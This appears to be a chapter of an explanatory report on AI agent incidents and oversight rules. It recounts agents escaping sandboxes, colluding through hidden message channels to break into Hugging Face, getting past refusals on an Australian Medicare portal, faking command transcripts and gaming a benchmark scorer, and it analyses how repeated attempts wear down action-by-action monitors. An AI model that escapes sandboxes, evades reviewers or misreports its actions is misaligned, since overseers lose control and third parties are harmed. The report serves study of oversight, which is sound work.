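One incident occurred in an internal evaluation based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The agent found a real improvement. It had been told to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit a pull request on GitHub. Its sandbox should have prevented this, but the agent spent an hour looking for a way out, found one and published the result. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

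The failure resembles prompt injection because text that the agent read while working overrode its instructions, though no attacker was involved. OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but this achieved little because other contestants had already seen it. Six later record entries cite it, including one produced by an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

In another case, the agent tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem. When an automated scanner blocked the first attempt, the agent worked around it and said so in both its reasoning and its comments to the user. Such disclosures prevent harm only if a person or a monitor reads them in time.

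OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It says monitoring during this limited trial revealed the problems, but doesn't say who noticed each one or how long that took.

### Why single-action checks miss harmful sequences

Most of the safeguards in earlier sections judge one action at a time. Deleting one inactive branch looks like routine tidying, so a reviewer that considers each command separately could approve forty deletions without noticing that the team has no branches left. Opening a pull request is also normal for a coding agent, but in the speedrun case it violated an instruction given much earlier. The agent had also spent an hour trying to leave the sandbox, which was a further warning.

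Persistence also wears down a reviewer that makes occasional mistakes. If the reviewer misses a harmful action with probability m, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − m)^n

Anthropic measured a 17 per cent miss rate for its reviewer. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one getting through would be 43 per cent for three attempts and 84 per cent for ten. But real attempts aren't independent. An agent that repeats the same command may be blocked every time, while one that learns from each refusal may get through more often than these figures suggest. A model that rarely gives up presents the same reviewer with more attempts to catch than one that stops at the first refusal.

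OpenAI therefore added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the agent is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, built new tests from the failures, and made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

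Monitoring a whole sequence of actions takes more compute than checking single actions. If a monitor rereads the full run after every step, its compute use grows as fast as the agent's. Rereading after every tenth step takes about a tenth as much compute, but the agent can then take up to nine more actions before the monitor notices anything.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no numbers for either result, or for false alarms. One missed action was a command to shut down every process the agent had permission to stop on the machine, which timed out before it ran. A low rating may be fair for a disposable machine, but the same command could do serious damage on a server running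 live services.

OpenAI then restored limited access. Over the several weeks to 20 July, it saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards, which is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor would have detected one.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On the day it published that post, OpenAI discovered that some of its other agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each task requires an agent to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions made clear that any other approach would count as a failure.

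Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These tasks made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, where they were not supposed to be able to communicate, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They gained control of parts of its live systems, collected login details and downloaded four private code repositories.

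METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked. They had found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anybody. Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

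OpenAI had deliberately left out several safeguards. It had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents without the automated reviewer and standard instructions used in its products. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of some models, but it had focused on staff's coding work rather than evaluations. Of the two remaining safeguards, the sandboxes failed, but general security monitoring raised alerts.

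| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym run but advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that somebody has taken administrator control of an internal service, and take it offline |
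| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate agents' activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
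| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified the source a week after the attack ended and 23 days after the 27 June alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

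The alert of 27 June is the most instructive part of the case, because a person investigated it, found the right cause and let the agents continue. Activity that looks like hacking may have seemed normal in a test of hacking ability. Even after the outage in July, the incident-response leaders didn't understand the significance of the message board.

OpenAI argues its current safeguards would have helped. In preliminary experiments, its automated reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. The instructions and harness from its coding product cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside a task to less than 1 per cent of the original level. OpenAI also says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

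These claims benefit from hindsight, since OpenAI now knows what to look for. An extra day's warning might also have changed nothing, because staff had received an alert two weeks before the break-in and decided not to stop the run. In June, they seem to have treated uncertainty as a reason to continue. A new rule addresses this weakness more directly. When the monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, the people on call have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. The company is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

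OpenAI also restricted network access from its research systems, extended reasoning monitors to training and evaluations, and shut down the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to that model's training, where the model had sometimes earned a reward by exploiting its environment when tools were missing or broken. It did this more often as training went on. In the evaluations, agents with more time to work were more likely to join the message board.

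### How far the investigation reached

METR's investigation supports the main facts about what the agents did, but not everything in OpenAI's account. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, so they relied on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR found mistakes in their work and expects that it missed others.

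OpenAI chose which period METR could examine, and it could remove non-public information, although METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed without a note. METR accepted no payment. It did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, response or planned changes, so the account of the alert on 27 June comes only from OpenAI.

The investigators also found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had made it appear that it had run one command when it had run another. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and the deception was aimed at the scoring program rather than at people. But supervisors usually assume that a transcript records what happened, and a sufficiently capable agent may be able to change it. Logs that the agent can't access would be safer evidence.

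METR had called for broader investigations of such incidents before it agreed on the scope of this one with OpenAI. These would cover which training caused the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower one first.

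### The Australian Medicare portal

An earlier incident did less damage but took much longer to come to light. In June 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicine in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament, reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Australia's public health insurance system, Medicare.

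When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent got past the refusals and opened non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, it had seen combined health statistics and internal file names. It also created a small test file on the server.

The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and nobody at the company or in the government noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI found it only because the attack on Hugging Face prompted a review of past model activity.

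| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 18 June | 0 |
| OpenAI discovers the breach | 11 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 10 September | 84 |
| Agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 89 |
| Prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 93 |
| Government announces it | 24 September | 98 |

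The date of discovery comes from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. (The breach took place early on 19 June in Australian time, so some accounts give that date.)

More than half of the delay passed before OpenAI knew about the incident, and better monitoring could have shortened that part. OpenAI then chose to wait another 30 days, which it told ITPro it had spent "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). There is a case for checking first, since a mistaken warning wastes the recipient's time, but anyone who found the portal's weakness could exploit it until the agency took the portal offline.

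The warning then moved slowly through the government. OpenAI had written to a mailbox for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff didn't see the email for almost 36 hours. They spent several more days confirming the problem, which they rated low-impact. The country's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived. A developer can therefore notify the right organisation and still fail to reach the people who need to act.

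At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer Jason Kwon said the company should have informed those affected much sooner, even with incomplete information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had already asked investigators to examine why government systems failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

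The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised and announced an Australian task force to prevent further attacks. The responsible minister asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer, better-protected government site. In November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including mandatory reporting of AI incidents within a set time. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that companies that report promptly should receive some protection from penalties. Without that protection, companies have a reason not to search their own records thoroughly.

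### A harm that the request does not show

The agents in these incidents tried to get past barriers, and those attempts could have alerted a supervisor. An agent can also harm someone through an action that looks ordinary, as in an Australian case where a gym-booking agent cancelled another customer's place.

Asking the user to approve the booking would not have revealed this. The request would show the class and the time, but not who might lose a place as a result, so even a perfectly attentive user would approve it. In the earlier rule for when to ask, r is zero for harm that the prompt doesn't show, so asking can't be worth the interruption.

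A prompt could help if the harness first worked out and displayed the consequences, for example "this will cancel another member's booking". A firmer safeguard would be a booking system that never lets one customer's agent cancel another customer's place. Only the gym or its software supplier can add that safeguard. As with the colleague's deleted branch, somebody outside the task is most likely to notice the harm.

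### What incident reports cannot show

Incident reports cannot establish how often agents fail. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but they shared messages and encouraged one another, so they are closer to one failure than to 700 separate ones. Dividing them by the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched would give a percentage for that evaluation, which had impossible tasks and missing safeguards. That percentage would be of little use for estimating how often an agent fails when it tidies a repository. AISI's tests have a known number of runs, but their conditions were just as unusual.

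The number of published incidents also depends on how thoroughly developers search for them. OpenAI's review covered billions of evaluation and training runs, and by October the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. It was spending over $500,000 a day on the search and using about 7,000 specialised processors. A developer that searched less would find and report fewer incidents, so it could look safer. At the Australian hearing, Anthropic said it had found no cases involving the country's government websites, but how reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly it searched.

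Two independent lists of incidents would allow a rough estimate of how many are missing. Suppose that developers find a incidents, affected organisations find b, and c incidents are on both lists. The estimated total is

a × b / c

For example, if developers find 100 incidents, affected organisations find 20, and 10 are on both lists, the total is about 200. Together the lists contain 110 different incidents, so about 90 remain unknown. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other, which is often false. Both sides easily notice spectacular attacks, so the method would underestimate the number of quiet ones. The Medicare breach would have been on only the developer's list, while Hugging Face and OpenAI each detected signs of the same attack. Mandatory reporting by both developers and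 affected organisations would provide better data for the estimate.

Near misses are even less likely to become public, because there is no victim to complain. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent's failed attempt to reach the internet on 8 May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reported that attempt only after the attack gave it a reason to search its records. Anthropic's collection of actions that staff refused or flagged is a rare record of near misses from ordinary work.

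## Surveys of developers and the rules on human oversight

A company can learn from an incident that an agent lacks safeguards. To find out beforehand whether it can stop the agent or see what it did, the company depends mostly on what the developer publishes. Regulators could require developers to build and describe these controls, but most rules so far are voluntary or not yet in force.

### What developers disclose

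*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. The researchers started from 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that people could use without programming. Each agent had to make at least three tool calls on its own, make changes as well as read information, and handle loosely worded requests. It also needed a large audience or a prominent developer. The 30 are 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

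Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each of 30 agents using public documents, websites and demonstrations, and a second person reviewed every entry. They ran no tests. Developers had four weeks to correct the drafts, but they gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries.

The researchers rated autonomy by the user's role. At level 1 the user directs the work, at level 2 the user and the agent share it, and at level 3 the agent leads but consults the user. At level 4 the user steps in only when the agent is blocked, and at level 5 the user only watches. Chat assistants mostly work at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. On business platforms, people work at level 1 or 2 while designing an agent, but the finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an event such as an incoming email.

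| Safeguard or test | What the researchers found for the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Pause or stop control | 20 document one, and 4 that run autonomously do not |
| Record of the agent's actions | 10 show detailed traces with reasoning, and 6 show only a summary of the reasoning |
| Usage monitoring | 12 offer none, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit |
| Sandbox | 9 document one |
| Developer's own safety results | 25 disclose none |
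| Testing by outsiders | No information for 23 |

On some business platforms, a company can only stop all its agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Staff may hesitate to stop an agent that is making bad bookings, because doing so could also shut down the agents that answer customers.

Developers disclose little even about their most autonomous agents. The AI Agent Index website lists 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy" and reports safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them. Nine of the 30 agents in the index have published capability scores.

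A safeguard may exist even if no one has disclosed it. The researchers wrote "None found" when they found no public information and "None" only when they could confirm that something was absent. Stop controls are documented for 20 of the 30 agents, so the number that have one could be anywhere from 20 to 30. Developers have published safety results for only five of the agents, but all 30 might have been tested internally. Some developers may share results only with customers, and the researchers relied on documents in English and Mandarin.

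A documented control may also not work well. The survey did not test how quickly any of the 20 stop buttons stopped an agent. It is therefore good evidence of how little a buyer can check from public material, but weaker evidence of how safe the products are. It also predates large changes to some of them, such as Anthropic's decision to make automated review the default in Claude Code.

### Scoring an agent from its code

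An inspector who can read an agent's code can check some controls without relying on the developer's description. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for running agents. They read the orchestration code, the part of the harness that passes messages between models, tools and people, but did not run the agents.

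They scored each application on five attributes. Two of these, the actions an agent can take and the environment it can reach, concern impact. The other three concern oversight: how the code limits exchanges between agents, when it requests human input, and what it records. Many of the scores depend on a single setting. For example, AutoGen's setting for human input can be "always", "terminate" or "never", and an application set to "never" gets the highest autonomy score for human involvement.

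| Attribute | Highest level of autonomy | Applications at that level | Agreement between raters (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Can run any code | 8 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Can reach the internet and the machine it runs on | 7 of 10 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | No limit on exchanges between agents | 3 of 10 | 0.67 |
| Human involvement | Never consults the user | 7 of 10 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Keeps no logs | 0 of 10 | 0.47 |

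The three raters agreed least about actions, which matter most for harm, because developers can add their own tools outside the framework. The method can also understate autonomy. An agent set to "always" asks for input after every step, so its code would earn the lowest autonomy score, even if the developer has given it an automatic reply that may let it carry on after a delay with nobody there. Nor can the method distinguish a useful approval request from one that appears at every mouse click.

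Inspecting code is still an inexpensive way to find agents that have no human checkpoint at all, and it avoids the danger of running an unsafe agent. Cihon and colleagues also found that developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings, so safer defaults in one framework could affect many products. But outsiders need access to the code, and 23 of the 30 agents in the index are fully closed. A regulator or a large customer could demand access that the public can't.

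### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
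- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

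These duties have not started yet. An amendment that the EU adopted in June 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys.

Many agents will fall outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. The Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment and the administration of justice. An agent that ranks job applicants is therefore covered, but one that only tidies code repositories or books flights normally isn't, even if it could do a lot of damage.

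General-purpose agents are harder to classify because the same product can book flights and rank job applicants. Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, such a system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant material, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the rest of the material shows that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. If the final guidelines keep this rule, a general assistant that books flights could fall under Article 14, while an agent built only for travel booking would not.

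A customer can also turn an ordinary agent into a high-risk system. If an employer adapts a travel agent to judge its staff by their spending habits, the employer becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then help with documentation, known limitations and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use.

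The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice describes how their developers can comply, including by testing models as parts of agents that use tools. However, the four risks that every developer must assess under the code are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, so everyday errors such as booking the wrong hotel fall outside them.

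### Stopping and reversing an agent

Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems built to work largely without people. In their view, the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company's role is distinct. The first two assumptions fail if an agent later gains a new tool, and the last fails if one company supplies the model, another the harness and a third the booking service.

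A stop control works best when there is an obvious moment to use it. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office vending machine. The agent found suppliers and managed the stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. By the end of the month it had lost money. The failure came from many sales together, so a supervisor with a stop button would have struggled to know when to press it. A limit on total losses would have suited this case better.

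Stopping an agent can also leave its work half done. If a traveller stops an agent after it has bought the flight but before it has booked the hotel, they may have a ticket they can't use. Article 14 deals with this in principle by requiring that the system halt in a safe state, but somebody has to decide what that state is. For a trip, a harness might reserve everything on cancellable terms and pay only when all the parts are available.

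Reversing an agent's output is even harder. When an AI system recommends rejecting a loan, a person can reverse the output by ignoring the recommendation. But a booking agent's output is a paid ticket, and reversing it depends on the airline's refund terms, which the agent's provider cannot override.

There is still a good case for the law's approach. Article 14 requires oversight measures to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so a provider can use spending caps, delayed payments or alerts as well as permission prompts, and a person need not approve every action. The Act also places the duty to design these controls on the company that can build them, rather than leaving each customer to find out that a system has none. In hiring or education, the chance to correct a wrong decision is usually worth the delay.

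The weaker part is the assumption that a person who can intervene will do so. Making overseers aware of automation bias is a reasonable legal aim, but Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. A provider could supply every control on the list, and the overseer could still notice little. The planted-error tests that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose would be better evidence of compliance than a training certificate.

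### Singapore's guidance and NIST's standards work

In May 2026, Singapore hosted an international meeting on AI safety that led to ten principles for managing the risks of agents. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including developers, academics and government officials, contributed to the resulting report. The principles include giving an agent only the access it needs, making its identity traceable, keeping records that others can audit, and being able to interrupt it.

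Under the principle on human oversight, an action's risk and reversibility determine when people intervene, and people can loosen approval requirements as the agent proves reliable. This resembles the earlier rule that a question is worth asking if r × q × L > c. How much evidence of reliability is enough depends heavily on how much harm a mistake could do.

Suppose a traveller who checks an agent's bookings catches 90 per cent of the wrong ones, and each check takes 25 cents' worth of time. For a non-refundable $1,000 flight, checking is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above 0.028 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the agent makes mistakes less often than that, someone would need to see about 10,800 similar bookings without a single mistake. For a hotel room that takes $2.50 worth of time to cancel, the threshold is 11 per cent and 26 flawless bookings are enough. No individual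 traveller will see enough flight bookings to stop checking them, though a company that pools its records might. The count should start again when the developer changes the model or the harness.

IMDA's framework, cited earlier for its advice on permission prompts, is more practical. IMDA asks organisations to limit an agent's risks in advance, make specific people accountable, apply technical controls, and help users meet their own responsibilities. It also asks them to require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible steps, which would include a non-refundable payment. The framework is voluntary, but organisations that ignore it are still bound by Singapore's laws.

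The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops standards that companies generally adopt by choice. Its interest in autonomy predates language-model agents. Cihon and colleagues cite NIST guidance from 2005 that rates unmanned systems partly by the complexity of their mission and the difficulty of their environment. In February 2026, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards, shared protocols and research on agents' security and identity. In a related project, NIST is studying how organisations should identify an agent, authorise it to act for somebody and log what it does.

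Singapore's framework therefore helps a company more in deciding when a person should approve a payment, while NIST's work is more relevant to whether the airline can tell who authorised it. A company could use both, since knowing whose agent made a payment doesn't show whether the payment was a mistake, and without a reliable record the company would find it hard to prove that its approval process was careful.

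### One wrong booking under each rule

An employee might ask an agent to book a trip to San Jose, meaning the city in California, and the agent might buy a non-refundable ticket to San José, Costa Rica, with the company's card.

| Rule | Who must be able to stop the agent | What someone must log | Who answers for the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, if the agent is high-risk | The person the employer assigns to oversee it | Events during its operation, recorded automatically | The provider for faulty design, the employer for poor use or supervision |
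| EU AI Act, if the agent only books travel | Nobody under Article 14 | Nothing under the high-risk rules | Other laws and the parties' contracts decide |
| Singapore's framework (voluntary) | People the organisation has made responsible | Enough to monitor the agent and trace its actions | The organisation, which should agree in advance how it shares duties with suppliers |
| NIST's initiative (voluntary) | No general requirement | No general requirement, though work on logging and identity is under way | NIST does not assign liability |

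Even in the first row, the AI Act doesn't decide who pays for the ticket. Authorities can enforce the duties of the provider and the employer, but a claim for the money would normally depend on contract or liability law. It may not even be clear that the agent made an error, since the employee did type "San Jose". Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act's accuracy requirement presupposes a clear standard of correctness, which many agent tasks lack.

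Products differ in whether they would give the employee a chance to notice the mistake. According to Staufer and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent asks for approval at sensitive steps such as checkout, while Perplexity's browser agent Comet carries on by itself once started. An approval request would help most if it showed the country and the refund terms, since "San José, $900" looks right to someone expecting San Jose.

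The airline may not know that an agent was involved. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of disclosing their involvement by default. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from. Digital Commerce 360 (2026), a trade publication, warns that this uncertainty makes it harder for merchants to detect fraud and establish who is responsible when something goes wrong.

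A signature identifies the agent, but to settle a dispute over a mistake the employer would also need the original request, the options the agent saw, the exact text of any approval prompt, the employee's response and the payment record. Different companies may hold these records, and Staufer and colleagues warn that when responsibility is spread across model developers, agent builders and deployers, none of them clearly bears it. An employer can reduce the problem by specifying in the contract, before the first booking, who keeps each record and who pays for each kind of mistake.
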